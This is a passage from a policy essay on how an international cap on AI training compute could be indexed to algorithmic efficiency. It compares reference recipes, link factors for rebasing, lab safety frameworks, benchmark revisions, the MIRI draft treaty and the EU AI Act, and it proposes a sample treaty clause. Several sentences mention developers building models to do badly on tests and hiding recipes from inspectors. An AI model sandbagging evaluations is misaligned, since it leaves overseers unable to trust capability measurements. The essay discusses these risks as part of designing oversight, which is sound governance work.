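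The most plausible substitute from that year is Meta's Llama 2. Meta trained the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. This took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the proposed cap. According to Beren, Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, so the recipe also meets the requirement that it resemble later practice, at least up to 2025.

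Meta published the Llama 2 model and a description of its training, but not the training text. Beren attributes almost all of Qwen3's advantage over Llama 2 to larger and better-chosen data, so the missing text matters. An inspector could instead train the Llama 2 architecture on a public collection, but would then have to measure the resulting curve from scratch.

Copying the way leading developers divide their compute between model size and data would also be a mistake. Patel and Han report that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data, relative to their size, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained on 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter needs about five times as much training compute to reach the same loss as a model that follows the rule. If the reference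 had those proportions and a later developer returned to the Chinchilla rule, the index would rise about fivefold without any new method.

### The best open recipe when the agreement takes effect

An agreement could instead adopt the best fully published recipe at the time of signing. A downloadable model is not enough, as Llama 2 shows. OLMo-2 is closer to what an inspector needs, because Ai2 released the training data and code along with the model. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, using slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Ai2 also published good settings for a series of small models, and Patel and Han could use those settings instead of searching for a learning rate themselves.

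Such a recipe passes more of the tests than any older candidate. It does not have to be as efficient as the leading laboratories' secret recipes, because the base cancels out when regulators compare recipes at a fixed level of performance. Regulators still need the laboratories' cooperation to measure the secret recipes.

The parties also need to define "best", since NeoX and the Pile show that a ranking can depend on the test and the scale. Before signing, they could train a few candidate recipes at several scales and reject any whose ranking changes. This would also show whether the chosen recipe has a similar slope to its main rivals.

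Using a recent recipe as the reference requires deciding how much of the training process to include, which hardly mattered for GPT-2. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now add reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on top of GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions and GPT-4o scored 48%, though the additional training probably used less than 10% of the original amount of compute.

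Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost much more to run. An index that covered only pre-training would miss that gain. An agreement signed today should therefore use a reference recipe that includes a published reasoning stage, and state how much computation each model may use to answer a test question.

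### A base that moves with each assessment

A fixed reference gets further from current practice every year. The alternative is to compare each new recipe with the one from the previous assessment. AI companies used a loose version of this in their early safety frameworks, which set out when they would test their models for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic also wanted the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because that margin is larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model shouldn't go from safe to dangerous between tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more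 than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set the interval at a factor of six, with additional tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

None of these companies named a reference recipe:

| Company | Trigger | Definition of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4× | Roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning |
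| OpenAI | More than 2× | None |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | A measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute |

Anthropic's definition has no starting date, so it doesn't specify which improvements to exclude. The natural reading is that the company compares each new model with the last one it tested, which moves the base forward every time. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, which would work as long as the company kept the same test text and tokenizer.

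Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* roughly equates a sixfold increase in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the Chinchilla rule, which gives about 2.2 times. The Kaplan rule would give 3.7 times, so even this rough estimate depends on an unstated assumption about the recipe.

The choice of reference could have changed when the tests took place. If a company keeps the modern transformer recipe and only adds compute, its effective compute measured against that recipe rises fourfold when its physical compute does. Measured against an LSTM, using Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, effective compute rises fourfold when physical compute has grown only 2.7-fold. This difference means some extra work for a company deciding when to run its own tests, but a government that used the same numbers to set a legal limit would need to choose the reference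 in advance.

The companies' later frameworks put more weight on measuring models' abilities directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes reports on whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and on the safeguards against that capability. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests and broader risk assessments, and added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026.

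A moving base passes the tests of scale and closeness to current practice almost by design. The companies' version fails the publication test, because the reference at each step is an unpublished model that only the company can retrain. Regulators could avoid this by using the best open recipe from the previous assessment as the reference, and training it alongside the new open recipe each time they move the base.

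## What happens to a cap when its index is rebased?

Rebasing should change the number in the law but leave the same training runs legal. To do this, regulators have to compare the old and new reference recipes and convert the number using the ratio between them. If they skip the conversion, or take the ratio from small test runs, they change the real limit without intending to.

### Joining the old series to the new one

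Statistical agencies join two baskets at a point where they can price both. Statistics Canada calls this point the link month. It values both baskets at that month's prices, and from the next month it multiplies the new basket's index by the level the old index had reached. If the old index stood at 160 in the link month and the new basket then becomes 5% more expensive, the published index rises to 168.

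With a training cap, the two series overlap at a level of performance instead of a month. Suppose a law sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP of the 2017 recipe, meaning the "retro" transformer. Inspectors divide that number by a developer's compute multiplier to find how many physical FLOP the developer may use. The parties now want the modern transformer as their reference:

1. They find the loss that the old reference reaches at the cap. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, it is about 2.45.
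2. They find the compute that the new reference needs for the same loss, which is 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. They divide the old reference's compute by the new one's. The link factor is about 2.4.
4. They divide the legal number by the link factor, so "10²⁴ FLOP of the 2017 recipe" becomes "4.2 × 10²³ FLOP of the modern recipe".

Every developer's multiplier also falls 2.4-fold, so the physical limits stay where they were:

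| Developer's recipe | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Physical limit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro transformer | 1 | 0.42 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Modern transformer | 2.4 | 1 | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| A recipe three times as efficient as the modern one | 7.1 | 3 | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

If the parties change the reference but leave the written cap at 10²⁴, a developer using the modern transformer is allowed to use 10²⁴ physical FLOP instead of 4.2 × 10²³, which is 2.4 times as much.

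A badly measured link does similar damage. A link factor of 1.2, the multiplier from runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP, would make less than a third of the necessary reduction and leave the restated cap twice as high as it should be. Even when measured at the right scale, the link factor is uncertain because the fitted curves are.

Agencies use different link factors for different products. Statistics Canada, for example, links each basic class of products separately. An agreement with several thresholds would likewise need a separate factor for each. Suppose the agreement also required developers to register any run above 10²² FLOP of the 2017 recipe. At the loss that recipe reaches with 10²² FLOP, the link factor is 1.95, so the registration threshold becomes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Applying the cap's factor of 2.4 would put it at 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 18% too low.

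### Links that follow one another

An agreement that lasts will rebase its index more than once, and the link factors multiply, as they do in Canada's chain of nine baskets. A chain of price links can drift, as ABS shows with an invented index of three kinds of socks. Prices and quantities change for two periods and then return to their starting values. A Laspeyres index that compares the last period directly with the first correctly gives 100, while the chained version gives 101.6.

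A chain of compute links has no such drift if every link refers to the same loss, because the intermediate recipes cancel out. It does drift if regulators fix the compute instead. Suppose they always train the incoming reference with 10²⁴ FLOP and work out how much compute the outgoing one would need to match its loss. They switch from the retro to the modern transformer, find a fault in the new reference, and switch back. The cap ends at 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 4% below where it started. With an LSTM in place of the retro transformer, the same two switches leave the cap at one-sixteenth of its starting value. Such reversals are plausible. Canada introduced a 2001 basket with December 2002 as the link month and had to link in a revised version in June 2004.

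Measurement errors accumulate across links. If each link is typically off by 25% in either direction and the errors are independent, ten annual links will together typically be off by a factor of about 2, and two five-yearly links by about 1.4. The total error is larger if the errors all point the same way. For example, if three links each make the cap twice as high as it should be, it ends up eight times too high. Errors could easily point the same way if regulators always test at small scale and each new recipe has a steeper curve than the last.

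### Ghana and Nigeria

Ghana and Nigeria show how rebasing can affect thresholds that nobody converts. In November 2010, Ghana moved the base year of its national accounts from 1993 to 2006. By the widely reported figures, its measured GDP rose by about 60%, which moved the country from the World Bank's low-income class to its lower-middle-income class. In April 2014, Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010, and its measured GDP for 2013 rose by about 89%.

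The revision didn't change how much Nigeria owed, but it raised measured GDP by 89%, which turns a debt of 20% of GDP into one of 10.6%. Tax revenue as a share of GDP falls by the same proportion, so the revision made Nigeria's debt look safer and its tax collection weaker. Ghana's new income class didn't by itself change the price of its loans, because eligibility for the World Bank's cheapest lending depends on a separate income cutoff and on creditworthiness.

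The World Bank was right not to raise its income thresholds by 60% for Ghana. The old accounts had missed much of the economy's growth since 1993, so the country's new income class was more accurate. Raising the thresholds by a link factor would have carried the undercount forward.

Linking the old and new indexes keeps a cap where it was, including any error already in it. If the old index missed a twofold gain in efficiency, the cap was already twice as high as it should have been, and even a perfect link leaves it that way. Regulators could convert the cap and correct the error at once, but developers would then see a single drop from 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and could not tell how much of it came from the change of unit. It is better to publish the conversion to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP first and then the correction as a separate recalibration.

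### METR's time horizons

Organisations that measure AI have already made several changes of this kind. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, although it had timed humans on only five of those and estimated the rest. The estimates moved by very different amounts:

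| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

A law that applied to models with a horizon above five hours would have exempted Claude Opus 4.5 in December and covered it in February, although the model had not changed.

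No single link factor can join these two versions, since the factor would be 0.43 based on the November GPT-4 and 1.55 based on GPT-5. METR didn't use one. It measured 14 of the 33 models again, and for its longest trend line it kept the old values of the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, unscaled. That line has a doubling time of 196 days in both versions, but the agreement depends on leaving those three values unscaled. Scaling them down by 35%, as the March GPT-4 would suggest, would make the new line steeper.

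For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, treats faster progress as the update's most relevant news. METR's own explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the quantity it estimates has also changed slightly.

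METR tried to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. On the old tasks, the new software alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimate from 289 to 270 minutes, so the new tasks must account for the rise to 320. For o3, though, the new software lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Some of this difference is noise, since the confidence intervals are wide. But when two things change together, the share attributed to each can also depend on the order in which the analyst changes them.

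METR's March 2026 correction changed only the method. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too flat and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% after METR effectively removed the penalty. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Aigazine had reported as about 14.5 hours, fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR did not need to link the old series to the new one, because it still had every model's results and could recalculate the whole series with the corrected method.

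METR also tested the effect of other reasonable choices. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. A model can therefore do strictly better and score lower, which would be awkward in a legal index.

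METR keeps both versions 1.0 and 1.1 available and dates each correction in a public log on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By May 2026, the page also carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR published a further update that November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models have to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models are still improving quickly at work that a computer can check, so the same model could be above a threshold based on one set of tasks and below a threshold based on the other.

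### Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, averages about a dozen tests with fixed weights, so it is more like a price index. It changed twice in September 2026. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), added two tests of professional work and dropped a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered. It also changed some of the grading and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%.

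Version 4.3 was in use by 9 September. According to Artificial Analysis's announcement, it uses a harder edition of one programming test and replaces a banking test with one on business software, but keeps each category's weight. On this version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 53 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 47.

Astra's six-point lead over Sol comes partly from the revisions to the index. When Astra came out a few days earlier, Artificial Analysis placed it beside Sol, in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. On version 4.2, Astra was four points ahead. Astra leads Sol by 19 points on the harder programming test, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for about two of the six points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the index on version 4.2 and shares first place with Astra on version 4.3.

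Neither announcement gives a link factor, and it's hard to see what a good one would be. If Astra and Sol had the same score on the earlier version, a factor calculated from Astra would be 13% higher than one calculated from Sol, whatever that score was. Changes in the level of such an index across versions therefore don't show whether a model has got better or worse.

The four revisions compare as follows:

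| Revision | Tasks | Method | Treatment of old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 170 became 228 | New test software | 14 of 33 models measured again, the three oldest kept unscaled |
| METR, March 2026 | Same | Penalty on steep curves removed | Whole series recalculated |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.2 | Two tests added, one dropped | New weights and grading | No link factor |
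| Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | One test upgraded, one replaced | Category weights unchanged | No link factor |

### When to rebase

Artificial Analysis held back changes to keep its index stable while major models came out. It then brought them forward because the leading models were improving so quickly that the index risked losing relevance. A company can choose its timing this way without much harm, but if a treaty body did so, any developer that lost from the change could suspect that somebody had picked the date to suit a competitor.

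Rebasing at fixed intervals removes that suspicion and gives everybody time to prepare, which they need because the old and new series have to run side by side. The IMF manual warns agencies to commit resources in advance, since they must price the new products while still pricing the old ones. METR had to test two models on its new tasks with the old software before the models' developers withdrew them, and several other models were already unavailable. Regulators can avoid that problem if they preserve the reference recipe's code and data, along with a machine that runs them.

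But rebasing on a calendar doesn't depend on whether the old reference still works. One obvious trigger for rebasing is the cost of training the reference. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, as in the earlier example, training the retro transformer to a loss of 2.45 costs about $10 million. Training an LSTM to the same loss would cost about $58 billion, so an agreement that started with an LSTM would need a new reference immediately.

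Cost is a weaker reason to replace a reference if regulators could afford it at the start. As long as the cap stays at the same level of performance, they need to train the old reference to that level only once. Each later recipe is then trained to match the recorded result, and these runs get cheaper as recipes become more efficient.

The problem is more serious when the test itself stops measuring what the agreement is meant to limit. The parties might want to replace loss on ordinary text with a test of long programming tasks, which a 2017 recipe may fail no matter how much compute it uses. If it does, they can't use that test to compare it with a new reference. They could instead train the best model that the old cap allows and make its score on the new test the new limit. However, two models with the same loss can get different scores on the new test, just as the scores of Astra and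 Sol diverged when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. The parties would have to choose which model's score to use, and no choice would leave every developer's limit unchanged.

That is the main drawback of keeping the test relevant, and a reason to change the test rarely. Replacing the reference recipe while keeping the test is much less disruptive, because linking the old and new recipes at a fixed loss leaves all the limits unchanged. The best time to replace the recipe depends on how much the slopes of the scaling curves differ. Suppose regulators run their tests at a hundredth of the cap and can tolerate an error of 25%. By the formula for the scale error, the new recipe's exponent can then exceed the reference's by just under 5% at most. The modern transformer's exponent is 4.5% above the retro transformer's, which gives an error of 23%, just within the tolerance. It is 39% above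 the LSTM's, which gives a sixfold error.

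## How could an agreement fix the reference and the rule for changing it?

The EU's AI Act and the most detailed proposal for a training cap both let officials change a compute threshold as methods improve, but neither specifies a recipe or a year to measure the improvement against. Tax and health-care laws tied to price indices define their bases more exactly, and the drafters of a training cap could borrow from them.

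### The implicit base in MIRI's draft

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier examples comes from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft contains three thresholds:

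| Amount of compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a model with more than this |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| 10²² FLOP | Anyone who wants to use more than this needs approval from inspectors on site |

The coalition's technical body can propose new numbers. In an emergency its Director-General can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the council's first members, and each has a veto.

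The draft tries to keep the training recipe fixed instead of using an efficiency index. It would allow runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that these would be algorithms from before the agreement. The methods available when the agreement takes effect are therefore its implicit base. But the list doesn't fix how techniques are combined, so a developer could combine them in a new way and do better than any recipe in use on that date.

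If the list works, efficiency gains will matter first below 10²² FLOP, where inspectors don't see the code. If somebody secretly developed methods 100 times as efficient as those on the list, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could match the largest legal run. At the historical rate of threefold a year, a hundredfold gain would take a little over four years, although the draft also restricts research to slow such progress. The monitoring threshold may therefore need to change before the cap does, and to recalibrate it, regulators would have to compare recipes at 10²² FLOP.

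The draft is also unclear about its base date. Scher and colleagues base their judgment of safe amounts of compute on mid-2025 algorithms, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the draft was written. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would be three to nine times as efficient by then. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP based on mid-2025 algorithms would then correspond to between 1.1 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP on the agreement's first day.

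Scher and colleagues leave the number at 10²⁴ FLOP and rely on a margin of safety, because leading models already use more compute than that. The margin is thin enough that one year of threefold progress would let a legal run match DeepSeek-V3, their example of a model near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An index would still fit into this draft fairly easily. Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP, so regulators could measure secret recipes as well as published ones. The technical body could test the resulting models and use the results to revise the thresholds, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. The draft also counts an operation in a shorter, less precise number format as at least one FLOP, and regulators would need to apply that rule to both the reference and the new recipe.

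Regulators would also need to adjust the limit on hardware. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster would need 730 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If regulators lowered the cap to a third of that and left the cluster limit alone, the same cluster could reach the new cap in 243 days.

### The EU's power to amend its threshold

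The AI Act uses compute to decide which models need closer oversight, and doesn't ban large runs. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the European Commission amends that threshold when technological developments make it necessary to keep the threshold able to "reflect the state of the art". The paragraph lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of such developments but gives no reference recipe, base year or test.

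As a result, it isn't even clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Lowering it as algorithms improve would keep it at a constant level of capability. But Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They conclude that the law covers a changing group of frontier models, which means the threshold should follow the frontier. Since the largest runs keep growing, it would normally rise.

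They also think the reference to hardware may be based on a misunderstanding. Better chips make each FLOP cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, but they don't change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do.

The Commission has been slow to use its power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The first substantive amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July and kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI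 Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Doing without an index

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now. It depends on a measure of performance, and researchers don't agree on which measure to use or when in a model's life to apply it. Fine-tuning or better prompting can raise a model's effective compute at little cost. Nobody knows the figure until after training, and outsiders may need a developer's confidential information to check it. If the measure is a set of tests, a developer could also build a model to do badly on them.

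Some of these objections apply less to a recalibrated cap. Heim and Koessler consider a rule that classifies each model by its own effective compute. Under a recalibrated cap, the law sets the limit in physical FLOP, so a developer knows the limit before training starts, and regulators need the index only when they revise it. Regulators still have to choose a measure and get access to secret recipes. Heim and Koessler themselves call effective compute highly promising and think a standard version could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

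They also argue that, under any index, efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may learn to cope with models of a given capability. A regulator who follows the index exactly holds capability constant, even if the risk from that capability has changed.

A threshold could instead follow the largest training run to date, which requires no reference recipe. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each type of threshold would cover. They assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and split the training share among model sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models each year, with a range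 of 6 to 35.

A steady number of covered models is convenient for an agency that has to examine each one. But a relative threshold can't replace a recalibrated cap, because the record for the largest run never falls. Better methods would make the best legal model more capable each year while the limit stayed the same. The limit would also start too high. Kumar and Manning cite two public models that had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft.

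*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Readers commenting on the announcement describe the plan as building many more data centres while deliberately slowing algorithmic progress. One commenter prefers the reverse, a "Plan A*" that restricts compute heavily and lets algorithms improve more slowly than now, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

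An index would have to meet different demands under the two plans. Under Plan A*, regulators would have to detect each new gain and lower the cap in response. Under Plan A, recipes would change little while compute grew, so an index based on an LSTM would rise without any new algorithm.

### What laws tied to price indices specify

Section 1(f)(3) of the US tax code, which raises income-tax brackets with inflation, has a link factor in the statute itself. The brackets used to follow the ordinary consumer price index. In 2017 Congress switched to a chained index, which allows for the way shoppers turn to cheaper goods, and made 2016 the year in which the two series join. For a tax amount with an earlier base year, the formula in the law is equivalent to

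adjustment = (old index in 2016 / old index in base year) × (chained index last year / chained index in 2016)

If the old index rose by 50% between the base year and 2016 and the chained index has risen by 20% since, the amount goes up by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. Congress did not have to rewrite every provision with an older base year. It also does not vote on the adjustment each year, because the formula determines the new brackets.

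Escalation clauses are contract terms that raise a rent or a wage with prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes both indices, advises people who write these clauses to name the exact index, the starting payment, the reference period and the adjustment dates, and to say what happens if the bureau revises the index or changes its base. Contracts usually use percentage changes instead of index points, because the size of a point depends on which period equals 100. A clause on compute should use ratios for the same reason.

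Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is an example of how to schedule a change of base. It raises payments to hospitals using an index of their costs called the market basket. A 2003 law required new weights more often than every five years, and the agency in charge chose to update them every four. The agency moved the base year from 2014 to 2018 for payments in fiscal year 2022, and to 2023 for fiscal year 2026. Hospitals can comment on each change before it takes effect. The new base affects later percentage increases but does not change the payment rate already reached.

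All three examples depend on prices that a government agency can collect. An index for a training cap would depend partly on information from the developers the cap restricts, so the clause also has to deal with their incentives.

### Who gains from an old or a recent base

Negotiators might agree on a cap of "10²⁴ FLOP of the reference recipe" and leave the choice of recipe for later. That would postpone most of the real decision. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give these limits for a developer who uses the modern transformer:

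| Reference recipe | Physical limit with the modern transformer |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Retro transformer | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| LSTM | Roughly 10²¹ FLOP |

The last figure relies on a very long extrapolation, but it would put the cap below the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. If the number in the agreement stays the same, an older, less efficient reference makes the cap stricter. Governments that want a strict limit would therefore favour an older reference, and developers with large clusters would favour a recent one.

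Companies that already own strong models might also want a strict limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft lets people keep using them. A lower cap on new models would keep those older models ahead of new competitors for longer.

Negotiators can avoid this dispute by first agreeing on the physical limit for a named recipe, then converting it into FLOP of the reference. The base then has no effect on the initial cap. It also cancels out of later changes if regulators compare recipes at a fixed level of performance.

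Another conflict would remain over whose recipes count. If the index covers only published recipes, a laboratory with a secret method three times as efficient can train a model with three times the effective compute that the limit was meant to allow. If the most efficient recipe anywhere sets a single cap for everybody, its owner gets the best legal model, while all other developers are limited to the same compute with worse methods.

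Giving each developer a separate limit, based on its own multiplier, would remove that advantage. But a laboratory that doubled its efficiency would then lose half its allowance, so it would have little reason to look for improvements and a strong reason to hide them. Less searching for improvements may be welcome in an agreement meant to slow AI down, but hiding them would make the index unreliable, which is an argument for a single cap.

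### A sample clause

The clause below assumes a single cap and the institutions in MIRI's draft. It applies to each of the draft's compute thresholds, with the 10²⁴ cap as the main example.

> 1. The reference recipe consists of the training code, data, tokenizer and settings that the Parties deposit with the Technical Body on signature. Each member of the Executive Council keeps a complete copy.

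A name such as "a 2017 transformer" is too vague, because the rule for dividing compute between model size and data can alone change the limit 18-fold. Depositing the training data practically requires an open recipe, because MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking a developer's data out of the developer's facility. The threshold on further training of existing models would also require depositing a finished model as the starting point.

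> 2. For each threshold, the reference performance is the result the reference recipe achieves with the threshold amount of compute. After pre-training, the Technical Body measures it by loss per byte on a sealed text. After all training, the Technical Body measures it by the score on a sealed set of tasks, with a fixed amount of compute per answer.

This paragraph fixes the performance level at which the base cancels out. Loss per byte allows fair comparison of recipes that split text into tokens differently. The tasks capture gains from reasoning training, which loss on ordinary text would miss. The Technical Body keeps both the text and the tasks sealed so that developers can't train on them.

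> 3. Each year, the Technical Body determines the least compute that any recipe known to it needs to match the reference performance. For each measure, it trains one model that exceeds the reference performance and one that falls short. It takes the geometric mean of the compute needed on the two measures.

Regulators don't need to extrapolate from small tests if they have one run on each side of the target. The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so governments can afford to measure at full scale. They would use small runs to decide which recipes are worth a full-scale run.

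Suppose the best recipe needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP to match the loss and 2 × 10²³ FLOP to match the task score. The geometric mean, which gives the two measures equal weight, is 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Equal weighting is a political choice, and the parties should make it before they know which recipes it favours.

Inspectors have the code and data, so they can train the models themselves. A developer therefore gains little by submitting a deliberately weak model, but could still evade the index by hiding a recipe entirely.

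> 4. The result becomes the new threshold on 1 January unless the Executive Council unanimously sets another figure and publishes its reasons. An emergency reduction by the Director-General remains in force until the Technical Body has measured the recipe that prompted it.

In MIRI's draft, a member who prefers a looser cap can veto a reduction. Under the rule proposed here, the reduction takes effect automatically, like inflation adjustments to tax brackets, and no single member can block it. The council can still depart from the index if both governments agree that the risk from a given capability has changed. The emergency rule covers sudden advances between annual measurements and replaces the thirty-day limit, which may be too short for a proper test.

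> 5. The Parties replace the reference recipe at every second review conference. The Technical Body proposes a published successor one year in advance and runs both recipes during that year.

MIRI's draft holds review conferences every three years, so changing the reference at every second conference would mean a new one every six years. A fixed date makes it harder to time the change to suit one developer. Medicare changes its base more often, but a price index needs new weights as spending shifts. This clause already requires new training recipes to be measured every year, so a new reference is needed mainly to reset the performance level if a test leaks or becomes too easy. Fewer changes also mean fewer measurement errors to multiply together.

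> 6. For each threshold, the link factor is the compute that the outgoing reference needs to reach the reference performance, divided by the compute that the incoming reference needs to reach it. Two laboratories, one chosen by each member of the Executive Council, measure this factor independently. A change of reference does not change any limit set in physical FLOP.

The last sentence gives officials and courts a way to settle disputes, because any conversion that makes a previously legal run illegal, or the reverse, must contain a mistake. It also requires the parties to treat any correction of an old error as a separate decision. If the two laboratories' results are close, the Technical Body can use their geometric mean, which gives the same answer whichever recipe is in the numerator. If they are far apart, a third laboratory should repeat the measurement.

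> 7. If the reference recipe can no longer be run, the Technical Body uses the trained reference models and recorded results it has kept. If it publishes no measurement by 1 December, each threshold falls by the average annual rate of the last three measurements until a new measurement replaces it.

If old software stops working on new chips, or a court orders the deletion of some of the training data, the Technical Body could still use the stored models to find the reference score on a new test without training anything. The second sentence deals with deliberate delay. If the cap stayed the same when no measurement appeared, any party that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to obstruct the tests.

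The parties would have to agree on a starting rate to use until there are three measurements to average. They would probably choose threefold a year because Scher and colleagues already rely on it. Under this clause, an error in that rate would last only until the next measurement.
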